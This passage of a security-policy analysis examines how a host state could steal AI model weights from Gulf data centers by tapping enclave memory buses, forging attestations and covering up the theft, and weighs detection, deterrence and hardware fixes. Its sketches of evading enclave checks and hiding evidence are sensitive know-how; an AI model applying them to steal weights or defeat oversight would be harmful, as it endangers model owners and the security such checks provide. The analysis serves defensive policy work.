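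Neither scale gives the probability of an attack. Common Criteria says that probability is hard to derive from an attacker's motivation, but that a highly motivated attacker will probably acquire the expertise and resources needed. A government can hire or buy everything that makes up the host's 17 points.

### The direct cost in dollars

The following example prices the host's attack. Apart from the rig, every figure is an assumption.

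| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer and analyzer | $1,000 | Upper limit from Chuang and colleagues |
| Practice server without accelerators | $50,000 | Assumption |
| Skilled labor | $500,000 | Assumption: ten specialists for two months, at $300,000 a year each |
| Access | $100,000 | Assumption: officials' time and a workshop |
| Lost machine time | $8,064 | Assumption: eight accelerators idle for 14 days at $3 an hour each |
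| Total | $659,064 | |

Labor makes up about three quarters of this total, and the rig less than a fifth of one percent.

The weights cost far more to make than to steal. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS based partly on interviews with 21 security experts, puts the investment in computing, data and labor behind frontier weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. The table below assumes that training a comparable model would cost $500 million and that the AI company would license a copy to the state for $50 million, although a company might refuse at any price.

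| Price of the rig | Direct cost of the theft | Share of a $500 million training cost | Share of a $50 million license |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.66 million | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| $170,000 | $0.83 million | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| $10 million | $10.7 million | 2.1% | 21% |

The fall in the price of a rig from $170,000 to $1,000 cuts the state's direct cost by about a fifth, but both totals are tiny compared with the price of the model. A $10 million rig would make up most of the direct cost, but theft would still be much cheaper than training or a license. Stealing the weights would cost as much as the assumed license only if the rig cost more than $49 million. The state can also reuse the rig.

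The other assumptions could be badly wrong without changing this result. With ten times as much labor, the theft would cost about $5.2 million, or 1% of the training cost. If the attack ruined 22 AI servers worth $400,000 each before it worked, it would cost about $9.5 million, or 1.9%.

A better objection is that the training cost overstates what a copy is worth to the host. A Gulf government can already pay to use the model, and stolen weights lose value when a better model comes out. Theft would add use without the owner's limits or monitoring, perhaps for a year or two. If that is worth only $5 million to the state, a $10 million rig would make the theft a bad bargain unless the state could reuse the rig several times, while a rig costing $1,000 or $170,000 would not.

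The price of equipment matters to a state only once it reaches millions of dollars, and the published rigs cost far less. It matters much more to hobbyists, small criminal groups and university laboratories, for whom a fall from $170,000 to $1,000 can decide whether they try.

### The cheapest remaining route

A thief with several ways to take the weights will normally choose the cheapest. If the routes cost *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on up to *C*ₙ, the cost of theft is

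*C* = min(*C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ)

In this example, which also uses assumed figures, the interposer attack costs a host state $0.66 million, recruiting an employee of the AI company costs $3 million, finding a software flaw costs $5 million, and stealing the weights from a data center in another country costs $20 million. A new processor that costs $1 billion to break would raise the cost of theft only to $3 million, because the state would recruit an employee instead. If the company then made its staff impossible to recruit, the cost would rise to $5 million. Securing the software first would not raise the cost, because the state would still have cheaper ways to steal the weights.

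Common Criteria applies the same reasoning. Evaluators list every attack scenario they can think of and assign points for the difficulty of each one that succeeds. The product fails if any successful attack scores too few points. The standard adds that one weakness may make another easier to exploit, so a product can be weak even if each of its flaws looks hard to exploit on its own. The minimum in the formula may therefore be too high.

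Recruiting staff is a plausible next route. An employee who controls the key server's list of approved programs could add one that copies out the weights, and the enclave would run it. Recruiting inside an American company is harder for the host than giving orders to Humain, but the recruit wouldn't have to carry anything out of the building, because the encrypted weights are already in the Gulf. RAND included a route among its 38 ways to steal weights if it found evidence that the route had been used, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

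Exploiting software flaws may already be cheaper than using the interposer on some machines. The attack on AMD's Milan processors needs no rig, so better memory encryption would not stop it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, the paper on that attack, notes that attacks on memory generally demand less of the attacker than fault injection, which disturbs a chip to provoke errors. If chip makers secured the memory bus, fault injection might become the cheapest hardware attack, though it would be more expensive than the interposer is now.

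The connection between owner and enclave may also be flawed. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues studied attested TLS, a protocol that combines an attestation report with an encrypted connection. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying the report, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). In a relay attack, the client checks a genuine enclave but encrypts its data for a malicious machine. The flaw affects a Meta system that processes WhatsApp messages and a product from Edgeless Systems. A host state controls the network at one end, so it might be able to divert a decryption key this way, depending on the protocol that the model owner's key server uses.

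IAPS describes two more attacks that favor whoever controls a site. An attacker can measure the power consumption or electromagnetic emissions of AI hardware to infer encryption keys, and today's chips are probably poorly defended against this. An attacker can also tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. G42 builds the campus in Abu Dhabi, so the Emirati state would have opportunities to tamper with these systems before an American operator moved in.

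Finally, the host state can steal the same model in another country. It has no more power there than any other foreign government, so the theft should be harder, although perhaps not by much. IAPS judges that the AI data centers Western companies are now building are not on track to withstand attacks by the most advanced states.

This last route limits how much security a Gulf site can usefully provide. Once taking the weights in Abu Dhabi costs the Emirati state as much as taking them in Texas, more protection in Abu Dhabi no longer reduces the risk that the state steals the model. At present the Gulf site is probably much the cheaper target, because it is the only place where the host controls the building.

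The cheapest way to steal the weights also depends on the thief. A foreign intelligence service without access to a Gulf data center might pay more for the interposer attack than for a software flaw. A measure that does nothing against the host may still raise the cost for other thieves.

### The case for requiring enclaves

The same argument about routes supports requiring confidential computing, because enclaves close the cheapest route. On a server without enclaves, an administrator can copy the weights out of memory with ordinary software. For a host state that owns the operator, this scores 3 points because it takes less than a day and requires a proficient person who already has the access, knowledge and tools. At the salary assumed above, a day of that person's time costs about $1,200.

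With enclaves, the same state has to spend about $659,000 and two months, and the score rises from 3 to 17. The direct cost increases about 550-fold, which is large by any ordinary standard of security, but the new cost is still about an eighth of one percent of the assumed training cost.

Enclaves give more protection against an administrator who acts alone. He also starts at 3 points, but to use an interposer he would have to learn hardware work, obtain a logic analyzer and take a server apart without his colleagues noticing. Two months of work (7 points), expert skill (6), several sessions at the machine (4) and the analyzer (4) add up to 21 points, which is rated High. Most dishonest employees would probably give up or look for something easier to steal.

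Enclaves help most against intruders who never enter the building. Chinese state hackers have penetrated critical American networks and stayed undetected for months or years, according to IAPS. If such a group obtained an administrator's password at a Gulf data center without enclaves, it could read the weights from memory and begin sending them out. With enclaves, the hackers would see only ciphertext even if they fully controlled the operating system. They would also need a flaw in the enclave or its program, or an accomplice on the site. American officials worry about both China and the Gulf states, so this protection may justify requiring enclaves even if the host state can get around them.

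The requirement also means that someone has to choose a server that the model owner accepts, shut it down, install the interposer by hand and put the server back into service. By contrast, an administrator can run a copying program at night on any server in the building, and a stranger can run one from another continent. The interposer attack takes skilled people who would know about the theft and could later talk about it.

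The requirement therefore limits who can attempt the theft, and it removes the option of copying the weights quietly from a desk.

| Attacker | Effect of enclaves |
|---|---|
| Remote intruder with administrator rights | Stopped, unless the enclave, its program or the key release has a software flaw |
| Administrator acting alone, without access to the hardware | Stopped, with the same exception |
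| Technician acting alone, with access to the hardware | Slowed by months, and probably deterred in most cases |
| Criminal group outside the building | Stopped from copying remotely; guards have to stop the physical attack |
| Foreign intelligence service without control of the site | Slowed; it needs a software flaw or recruits on the site |
| Host state, where an American company operates the machines | Slowed; it has to seize a server or get help from inside |
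| Host state that owns the operator | Slowed by about two months, at a cost of under $1 million |

For the last two rows, Wombatech also notes that large cloud companies' physical security makes an attack like TEE.fail much harder, but that it is unclear whether a government with a valid subpoena could compel these companies to attack their own enclaves. An American operator in Abu Dhabi could contest such an order or refuse to help, at some risk to its staff and license, whereas Humain is owned by the state that would give the order.

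## Whether the model owner would detect the theft

A direct cost of about $659,000 will not stop a government from stealing model weights. But the claim that confidential computing makes theft costlier also includes the claim that the model owner would notice the theft and the host state would suffer for it. The threat of these consequences could be a much stronger deterrent, because the Gulf states depend on American companies for chips and models. It works only if evidence of the theft reaches someone the host does not control, and that person's government or company acts on it.

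### What an attestation report contains

Enclaves produce one kind of evidence themselves, the attestation report. Rezabek and colleagues describe the main fields in a report from Intel's TDX:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Security version numbers | How recent the processor's trusted firmware is |
| Module measurement | A fingerprint of the Intel module that separates enclaves from the hypervisor |
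| Attributes | The enclave's security settings |
| Initial measurement | A fingerprint of what the enclave contained when it started |
| Runtime measurements | Fingerprints of the firmware settings, operating system and applications that loaded afterwards |
| Report data | 64 bytes that the enclave fills in, such as a public key or a random number from the verifier |

All of these concern firmware, software or configuration. The processor computes the fingerprints from the code and data it loads. A passive interposer changes neither, so the fingerprints stay the same. No field records whether anyone has opened the case or what is plugged into the memory slots.

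Chuang and colleagues studied BuilderNet, an Ethereum project that relies on TDX and processes millions of dollars a month. They found that a malicious operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users "without being detected". They used a test instance rather than the live system, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual.

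The attestation report also omits some software. A server gives each virtual machine tables describing its hardware, and these can contain small programs that the operating system inside the enclave will run. A program in a malicious table can read and change the enclave's private memory. The Ritual engineer writes that Google's cloud passes the tables through an unmeasured interface and publishes no signed reference values for them.

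Attestation could work better against attacks that disturb the memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) reports that existing attestation protocols cannot detect this, and presents a prototype, HammerWatch, that can. HammerWatch collects error records from the memory hardware and uses a separate security chip to protect them from later alteration. But a working passive interposer causes no memory errors for HammerWatch to collect. A badly soldered interposer might cause a few, but so would an aging memory module.

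### Signs of tampering

An interposer attack leaves other traces, most of them in the host's building.

| Sign | Who controls the evidence | How a host could suppress or explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A listed server goes offline | The operator knows the reason; the owner sees only that the server has stopped answering | Call it a repair |
| Memory runs slowly | The operator; also the owner's program, if it is running | Attack while no model is loaded, then restore the speed |
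| Somebody has opened the chassis | The operator's technicians, and any case switch that reports to them | Record a memory replacement, or clear the log |
| A seal is broken | Whoever inspects the seals | Fit a copy, or blame a repair |
| Cameras record the work | The operator or its guards | Delete the footage, or stage the work as maintenance |
| The key server receives an unusual request | The model owner | Time the request to follow a real restart |
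| The weights surface elsewhere | Whoever finds them | Keep the copy secret, or blame another site |

If Humain is the operator, the Saudi state controls the evidence for the first five signs, except what the owner can see over the network. At Stargate UAE, American employees would see much of this evidence first, so the host would have to deceive them, silence them, or take the server and accept that they know.

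Even authentic evidence can be hard to interpret, because servers often break down. Suppose each of 1,000 listed servers goes offline for repair once a year, and the host attempts one theft every ten years. The owner's test flags 90% of thefts and 1% of genuine repairs. It would produce an average of about 10 false alarms and 0.09 real ones a year, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The owner could use such an alarm to decide which server to inspect, but not as grounds for accusing a government.

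Slow memory is a more specific sign. WireTap slowed the server's memory, and the owner's loader could time its memory accesses and not request the decryption key if they took too long. This might protect a secret inside the loader's enclave, but not the attestation key, which the host can extract when the loader isn't running.

The key server's log is the only record the owner holds from the start. If 1,000 servers each restart once a month, the log gains 12,000 entries a year, and a forged report needs to add only one. The owner can check whether each server that received a key later answered customers' questions, and investigate any that didn't. The host can get around this check by forging a request in the name of a server that is about to restart, then letting the real server make its own request a few minutes later. The owner would see two requests, and the host would say that the first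 startup had failed. If the host instead reads the key out of a genuine enclave after a planned restart, the log contains no extra entry.

A stolen copy of the weights may never appear elsewhere, because a state that wants a model for its intelligence service has a strong reason to keep the copy secret. If a copy did appear, the owner would still have to show which data center it came from, since the same weights may run in dozens. The owner could mark each data center's copy with small, harmless changes to the weights, although a thief who trained the model further might make the marks harder to detect.

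The Ritual engineer argues that interposer attacks are "loud" because somebody has to get the equipment past armed guards and biometric locks, install it and come back out with the data, and everyone involved is a possible whistleblower. The engineer contrasts this with a secret legal order, which a cloud company's lawyers can satisfy without anyone visiting the server. This is a good argument about an intruder at a Google data center, but a host state can combine the two methods by ordering the operator to admit its technicians and forbidding the staff to mention it. The people who knew would then be state employees or residents subject to the state's laws, and would risk much more by talking than an employee in California would.

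### Ways to put the evidence in the owner's hands

An owner can try to collect evidence that the host cannot erase by posting its own staff at the site, inspecting without warning, fitting seals and sensors that report abroad, or keeping logs outside the country.

Resident staff can notice things that a checklist omits, such as a server on a workbench or a colleague who has stopped answering questions. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, including nearly 100 engineers. Most presumably do not guard servers. To deter a theft, the owner would need people on every shift with access to every hall, and some of them would have to be willing to report the host's government while living under its laws.

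Microsoft's Data Guardian program reverses these roles to reassure European customers about an American company. Only Microsoft personnel who live in Europe control remote access to its European cloud systems, and tamper-evident logs record that access. The European staff have their own governments' support, whereas American staff in Abu Dhabi would be watching the government that issues their visas. The program also covers remote access rather than technicians working on the hardware. Still, it shows that a cloud company will accept restrictions on its staff based on where they live when customers demand it.

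Surprise inspections are unlikely to find the interposer itself. If the host opens one of 1,000 servers for a single day in the year, and inspectors examine 50 servers on each of 12 random days, they have about a 0.16% chance of examining the right server on the right day. Seals greatly improve the odds because a broken seal stays broken. Inspectors who check a different 50 servers each month would cover 600 in a year, giving them roughly a 60% chance of checking the opened one, assuming the host cannot copy the seal. The owner's staff would have to witness every honest repair and reseal the server afterwards, because otherwise a broken seal would not be evidence of tampering.

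The United States might have the right to inspect. Chavez (2025) reported in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that chip export licenses for both Gulf countries were expected to require logging, auditability and American inspection rights. But since July 2026 the UAE government and approved companies have not needed licenses for these chips, so any inspection rights there would have to come from the terms of a company's approval or from a separate agreement. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the US Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the country. That officer works with the Emirati authorities to stop smuggling, which is different from checking servers for signs that those authorities have opened them.

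Sensors would shorten the time between tampering and its detection. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests having an outside party certify a site's location and the integrity of its hardware, and using intrusion detection to catch later physical access. It names Apple as a precedent. The Proof of Cloud Alliance has not yet introduced its planned automated checks, which would include continuous monitoring, according to the Ritual engineer.

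A sensor that reports abroad depends on the host's power and network. The owner can treat a lost signal as an alarm and stop releasing keys until the signal returns, so the host can't avoid detection just by cutting the cable. But after the Iranian strikes, an outage in the UAE may have nothing to do with theft. Shutting down the service at every interruption will annoy customers, but waiting a day to respond gives the host that day to try to take the weights. Some sealed devices avoid this problem by erasing their keys when somebody opens them.

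Logs stored in the United States stop the host from deleting entries. If every door opening, server restart and camera frame is logged there within seconds, the host has to prepare its deception before the theft. It can still falsify what goes into the log. For example, a technician could record a faulty memory module while fitting an interposer. A tamper-evident log would not reveal this, because it only shows whether existing entries have been changed.

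These measures are stronger together. To open a sealed server at Stargate UAE undetected, the host would have to get past the American shift, copy the seal, and supply false camera footage and a believable repair record, all at once. At a Humain site, the owner would need Saudi permission for each of these measures.

### The Microsoft and G42 agreement

The nearest precedent in the Gulf is the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Microsoft and G42 signed in April 2024 when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between the two companies, drafted in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft says the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks. It also says it has built a compliance system based on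 industry auditing standards.

Neither company has released the text. Chavez pieced together some of its terms from public reporting:

- A joint committee of Microsoft and G42 is meant to meet every quarter to review compliance and risk.
- G42 checks its customers' identities in order to exclude Chinese entities.
- Breaches can lead to financial penalties, and disputes go to arbitration in London rather than to Emirati courts.
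- Microsoft has considered a "vault-within-a-vault", which would physically and logically isolate the chips and model weights inside G42's data centers.

The last of these would help most against an interposer, but Microsoft has said only that it considered it. Neither Microsoft's description nor Chavez's mentions seals on servers, camera footage stored abroad, or surprise inspections. G42 also sits on the committee that would review any evidence, and the committee meets quarterly, which is slow when copying the weights takes an afternoon. London arbitration is useful against a company that breaks a contract, but it would help Microsoft less if the Emirati state took the weights and G42 could say that it had to obey the law.

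The agreement also appears to cover only the cloud systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's buildings. As of October 2025, Chavez had found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE or for Humain's projects with Amazon and NVIDIA. The only publicly known enforcement terms therefore apply where an American company already runs the machines, not at the sites Humain operates.

### What American intelligence would see

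An owner that finds nothing might still learn of the theft from its government. But Konstantin Pilz, a researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project, told the newsletter Transformer that the United States would have more limited intelligence capabilities abroad to investigate and prevent theft. He was discussing theft by China, and his point applies at least as strongly to theft by the host state. If the server is in Texas, federal agents can get a warrant, seize it and question the technicians, but in Riyadh they would need help from the Saudi government, which would itself be the suspect.

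American agencies spy on foreign governments and might intercept messages about a theft that involves ten specialists and several officials. These messages could be more likely than a broken seal to reveal the theft. But interception is a poor basis for a security requirement, because the model owner cannot count on it or check it. An agency that intercepted such a message might also block public use of the information to protect its source.

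### Deterrence as an expected cost

A thief who weighs the risk of discovery faces an expected cost of

*T* = *C* + *qP*

where *C* is the direct cost, *q* is the probability that the United States discovers the theft and can attribute it, and *P* is what the penalty would cost the host state.

The main penalty is loss of access to chips and models. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) calls the threat of cutting off future export licenses the US government's strongest tool, because AI chips last only three to five years. A chip cutoff takes effect slowly. If a data center's chips last four years and their ages are evenly spread, it still has half of them two years after the last delivery and could run stolen weights on those. The model owner can act faster by withholding its next model, which would hurt more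 as the stolen one went out of date.

Suppose a full cutoff would cost the UAE $5 billion, about a third of the $14.4 billion that Chavez estimates for Stargate UAE. The $5 billion is an assumption, like most of the figures in the earlier example. With *q* at 1%, the expected penalty is $50 million, about 76 times the direct cost of $659,000. The expected penalty exceeds the direct cost if *q* is above roughly 1 in 7,600. Even poor detection can therefore matter more than the direct cost of the theft, if the penalty is real.

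### Whether the penalty is credible

The United States has recently been removing the controls it would have to reimpose. The Federal Register notice of July 2026 gives Emirati government agencies license-free access to advanced chips, so the state that might steal the weights can also buy hardware to run them. Its stated reasons include the UAE's role in the war with Iran and Emirati investments in the United States worth over $1 trillion. Freifeld (2026) adds in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the change creates revenue opportunities for American technology companies. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return.

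Companies also have reasons to hesitate. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including more than $10 billion on data centers. An American embargo would leave many of those buildings without new chips. Chavez warns that Gulf money may "invert leverage" by drawing American AI companies toward Emirati and Saudi priorities, and that revoking licenses is expensive, politically difficult, and happens only after the damage is done. A company that found weak evidence of theft might fix the problem without telling Washington.

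There are still reasons to take the threat seriously. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy caution that headline investment figures often include projects already under way, so the United States may have less to lose than the totals suggest. Washington has also held back chips before. In September 2024 Microsoft was still waiting for licenses to ship some components for its work with G42, according to a Financial Times report cited by Transformer. A year later a Microsoft executive told Semafor that meeting cybersecurity and physical security conditions had laid the groundwork for further approvals (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, 2025). A government that has obtained chips by meeting such conditions would risk future supplies by stealing weights.

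Under the current rules, the approvals of G42 and its subsidiary Core42 expire on April 6, 2027 unless the Commerce Department gives further notice, according to *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe. American officials could punish the two companies by letting the approvals lapse, which takes less political courage than an embargo. They could punish Saudi Arabia by refusing Humain's next license.

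The chance of punishment after discovery is therefore less than certain. If that chance is *r*, the expected cost becomes

*T* = *C* + *qrP*

The table shows the probability of discovery above which theft is not worthwhile, assuming the same direct cost and $5 billion penalty.

| Value of the stolen copy to the state | Discovery needed if punishment is certain | If punishment follows half the time | If punishment follows one time in ten |
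|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.09% | 0.17% | 0.9% |
| $50 million | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| $500 million | 10% | 20% | Nearly 100% |

A few resident staff and some good seals might be enough to deter the theft of a copy worth $50 million if the United States is fairly likely to respond. If the copy is worth $500 million, the owner needs either excellent detection or a government that will certainly act. Lower chances of detection and response might deter a cautious ruler, since losing the American alliance could cost far more than $5 billion. The chances would have to be higher to deter a ruler who thought the alliance was safe.

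Confidential computing adds to this deterrent by forcing the thief to involve more people and handle a server. If that raises the probability of discovery from 1% to 3%, and punishment follows half the time, the expected penalty rises by $50 million, while the direct cost of the theft rises by less than $1 million. The claim that confidential computing makes theft costlier for a state therefore rests almost entirely on detection. But the enclave raises no alarm when someone taps the memory bus, so the increase from 1% to 3% depends on witnesses and records that the host does not control. At a site where Humain employs the technicians, keeps the camera footage and answers the owner's questions about repairs, the increase may be close to zero, and the enclave would then add little to the thief's expected cost beyond the direct cost.

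## Hardware that would resist an operator with physical access

Where the operator keeps the camera footage and employs the technicians, an assurance claim has to rest on the machine itself. The Common Criteria scale, which scores the difficulty of attacks, gives an idea of how strong the machine would have to be. For the top rating, an attack must score at least 25 points. If the host state owns the operator and the chip design is published, all of those points have to come from the skill, equipment and time the attack requires. An attack that needs experts in several fields (8 points) and several kinds of custom-made equipment (9) scores 17, so it would also have to take more than two months. The published interposer attacks require far less than this.

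### Encryption that varies with every write

Today's server processors leave two openings on the memory bus. Equal data at the same address produces equal ciphertext, and old ciphertext still decrypts if somebody puts it back where it came from. A processor can close both with a version number for each 64-byte line of memory that changes at every write. In simplified form, it computes

*C* = *P* ⊕ AES(*K*, *a*, *v*)

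where *P* is the plaintext, *a* its address, *v* the version, *K* a secret key and *C* the ciphertext. Suppose AES gives 1011 for version 1 and 0110 for version 2. An enclave that writes 0011 twice to the same address sends 1000 the first time and 0101 the second. An observer can't tell that the two values were equal, so the dictionaries of WireTap and TEE.fail don't work.

A version must never repeat at the same address under the same key. If it did, an observer could XOR the two ciphertexts, which cancels the AES output and leaves the XOR of the two plaintexts. The processor therefore has to store the version of every line. With 1 TB of memory, there are about 17 billion versions, far too many to fit on the chip, so the processor has to keep them in ordinary memory, where an attacker can change them.

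A check value computed with a secret key from the ciphertext, address and version reveals most changes. But an attacker who restores an old line together with its old version and check value passes the test, because the three match. To ensure that the data is current, a property called freshness, the processor needs a record of the latest version that the attacker can't roll back.

### The tree in early SGX

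*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes how Intel provided freshness in the first version of SGX. The processor arranges its counters in a tree and keeps only the top level on the chip.

The versions of eight neighboring lines of data are stored together in another line of memory, which has its own check value. The processor computes that check value using a counter from the next level up. Suppose a line of data is at version 5, and an attacker copies it, the line holding its version, and both check values. The enclave then writes new data, which raises the version to 6 and the counter from 11 to 12. If the attacker puts back everything he copied, the data matches its version, but the line of versions fails its check because its check value was computed with counter 11 and the processor now uses 12. The attacker could restore that counter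 as well, but a counter at the next level up protects it in the same way, and the top counters never leave the chip.

If a check fails, the processor discards the data and locks the memory controller. The machine hangs and restarts with new keys, so a forger gets one guess per restart. Gueron estimates that successfully forging a 56-bit check value would take about 2 million years, even if each restart took an unrealistically short one millisecond.

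This design would have stopped the dictionary attacks of 2025 and the replay of old data in Battering RAM. It doesn't hide which memory addresses the processor uses. Gueron excludes hiding them from the design's aims, and the Membuster attack later exploited the exposed addresses.

### A newer attack that only freshness would stop

Intel's current processors offer optional check values without freshness. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that bypasses them with an interposer for DDR5 memory, built from $159 of parts, not counting research or assembly. The device introduces an error into selected write commands, so the memory module rejects them, and then suppresses the module's error signal. The old ciphertext stays in memory, and the processor receives no signal that the write failed.

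To forge an attestation on Intel's TDX, the attacker starts a virtual machine of his own. Intel's trusted software clears a page of memory for that machine's address tables, but the interposer drops the clearing writes. The page keeps contents the attacker prepared in advance, which decrypt into table entries pointing to any address he chooses. His machine can then overwrite its own recorded fingerprint with that of an approved program. The optional check values don't prevent this, because the attacker's machine makes the change under its own key.

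For a model owner, this is worse than the theft of an attestation key because the host doesn't have to extract anything. A genuine processor on the owner's list signs a report with the right fingerprint, and the key server sends the decryption key to the attacker's program. The interposer also runs at the memory's full speed, so a loader that checks for slow memory would not detect it.

In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could also attack somebody else's enclave. They corrupted the setting that forbids debugging, which had a 50% chance of working on each attempt, then read the enclave's memory through the debugging interface and restored the setting. The optional check values do stop this attack. A tree like the one in early SGX should stop both attacks, because a memory line that missed its last write would have the wrong version number.

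### What the tree cost and why servers dropped it

Gueron tested a program that plays Go on ten inputs and found that the memory protection slowed it by 2.2% to 14%, with an average of 5.5%. The program fit entirely in protected memory, so the figures don't include the much slower process of moving pages in and out. Programs could use 96 MB of a 128 MB protected region, and most of the rest held versions and check values.

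Early SGX ran on desktop processors and small servers, but cloud customers wanted to put whole applications into enclaves on servers with several processors. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why Intel's engineers thought the integrity tree could not be extended to protect that much memory. Adding counters on the chip increases the protected memory only in proportion. Adding a level to the tree increases it eightfold, but also adds a memory access to every full check.

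The 128 MB design keeps 4 KB of counters on the chip, and its slowest kind of read takes 6 memory accesses. Protecting 1 TB with the same 4 KB would add five levels to the tree and raise that to 11 accesses. To avoid the extra levels, Intel would have had to put about 43 MB of counters on the chip.

Intel deliberately dropped the tree and accepted a small delay for encryption. In March 2021, more than four years before TEE.fail, it published a comparison by Johnson and colleagues that lists integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks as "Yes" for the old design and "No" for the new one.

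The same servers do protect enclave traffic against replay on the link between two processors. Intel encrypts that traffic using a counter and also protects it against tampering. Replay protection adds little overhead here because each end only has to count messages, whereas memory needs a version number for every line.

### Prospects for a return

Some of the old overheads have fallen. Wang, Kotra and colleagues (2024) report in *Counter-light Memory Encryption* that newer designs pack the counters so tightly that versions and tree together take only 1.6% to 3.2% of memory. The check values can go into the spare capacity server memory has for error correction. Intel already puts its optional 28-bit check values there, which weakens error correction.

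Wang and colleagues found that today's encryption also slows programs with irregular memory access, by 9% on average on an Intel server processor. The processor can't begin decrypting until the data arrives, which adds about 10 nanoseconds to each access. With version numbers, it can often compute the AES output while it waits. But programs with irregular access also need version numbers that aren't in the cache, and fetching them uses memory bandwidth. Caching nearly eliminates this extra traffic for programs that read memory in order.

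Wang and colleagues' design gets 98% of the speed of unencrypted memory on irregular programs, partly by reverting to encryption without versions whenever memory is busy. It would make a server faster, but it offers no protection against physical replay and so would not stop DDRop.

AI inference should suit a tree better than most server work. A model typically reads its weights in order and doesn't change them while it runs, so an old copy of a weight is identical to the current one and an attacker gains nothing by replaying it. Only the memory that changes needs protection against replay: keys, the enclave's control data and its address tables. Tables for 1 TB in the usual 4 KB pages take about 2 GB. A processor could protect a few gigabytes with a tree and leave the weights under ordinary encryption. Wang and colleagues write that some processors, including the one they tested, already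 contain circuits for both kinds of encryption. If so, lack of demand may be a bigger obstacle than engineering.

Another approach puts the cryptography into the memory. In *YAVIN*, a research design by Fang, Tegge and colleagues (2026), the processor and the memory agree on a secret key, and only authenticated ciphertext crosses the bus. It is meant for small devices outside data centers. Encryption made small language models take 34% longer to run with 8-bit weights and 9.3% longer with 32-bit weights. The design's security also depends on the memory chip, so the host would have reason to attack that chip instead of the bus.

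Intel plans to move away from the old design. SGX will end with the Xeon 7, according to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is switching to TDX, which has never had the tree. ServeTheHome describes a memory encryption engine and Rowhammer protection in the 2027 Xeon, but neither provides freshness. The Battering RAM researchers said that defending against the attack would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption, according to The Hacker News (2025).

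### Where the weights sit in an accelerator

The weights are in the accelerator's memory most of the time. In a modern AI GPU, this memory is made up of stacked chips in the same package as the processor, connected to it by microscopic wires. To produce each token, the GPU reads the weights it needs, a block at a time, and multiplies them on the processor. Reading 200 GB of weights once takes 25 milliseconds at the 8 TB per second that VentureBeat gives for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, and about 9 milliseconds at the 22 TB per second of its successor, Rubin.

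There is no slot between this memory and the processor where an attacker could insert an interposer. He would have to remove the cooling plate, open the package without breaking it, and make contact with wires far finer than those on a circuit board, while the GPU keeps running. A typical stack has 1,024 data wires, but he could record a few at a time and assemble the pieces, because the weights are the same on every pass.

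On the older H100, which leaves this memory unencrypted, such a tap would yield the weights. NVIDIA already sells Blackwell with encryption for both GPU memory and the links between GPUs, so a tap there would yield ciphertext. In *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues judge that memory integrated with the accelerator is difficult to attack physically. Their judgment is reasonable, but it is based on how the package is built, not on a test by people with a laboratory and a supply of GPUs.

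The links are easier to reach, because they run through boards, connectors and cables. The weights may cross them while the model loads. After that, the links carry mostly intermediate results, so someone who taps them learns more about customers' questions than about the weights. Encryption on the links closes this route if it also rejects altered and repeated messages.

### Rubin's rack-scale protection

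In January 2026, NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack and reports that it encrypts every bus, including the links between GPUs. A frontier model spread over dozens of GPUs would then stay encrypted wherever it leaves a chip.

Encrypting the rack's buses is a real improvement against a thief who taps a cable. It doesn't show that a main processor's memory is safe, because Intel's and AMD's memory buses were also encrypted when researchers attacked them. That depends on whether the encryption varies with every write and detects missing or repeated writes, and VentureBeat's account covers neither. The rack uses NVIDIA's own processors, so the published attacks on Intel and AMD would need further work before they could succeed there. But a model owner can't claim the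 weights are safe on that basis, especially while NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, a 2025 talk on enclaves for groups of accelerators, Shannon Egan said that secure links, protection of device memory, and attestation with key management still needed work. Rubin at least partly addresses the first two, but interposer attacks compromise attestation.

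### Taking the main processor out of the chain

On an NVIDIA system, the main processor's enclave receives the decryption key, so the processor's memory bus is a weak point however well the GPU is protected. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design from Huawei for its Ascend accelerators, removes the need to trust the main processor. The accelerator attests itself and decrypts the model, and the rest of the server handles only ciphertext.

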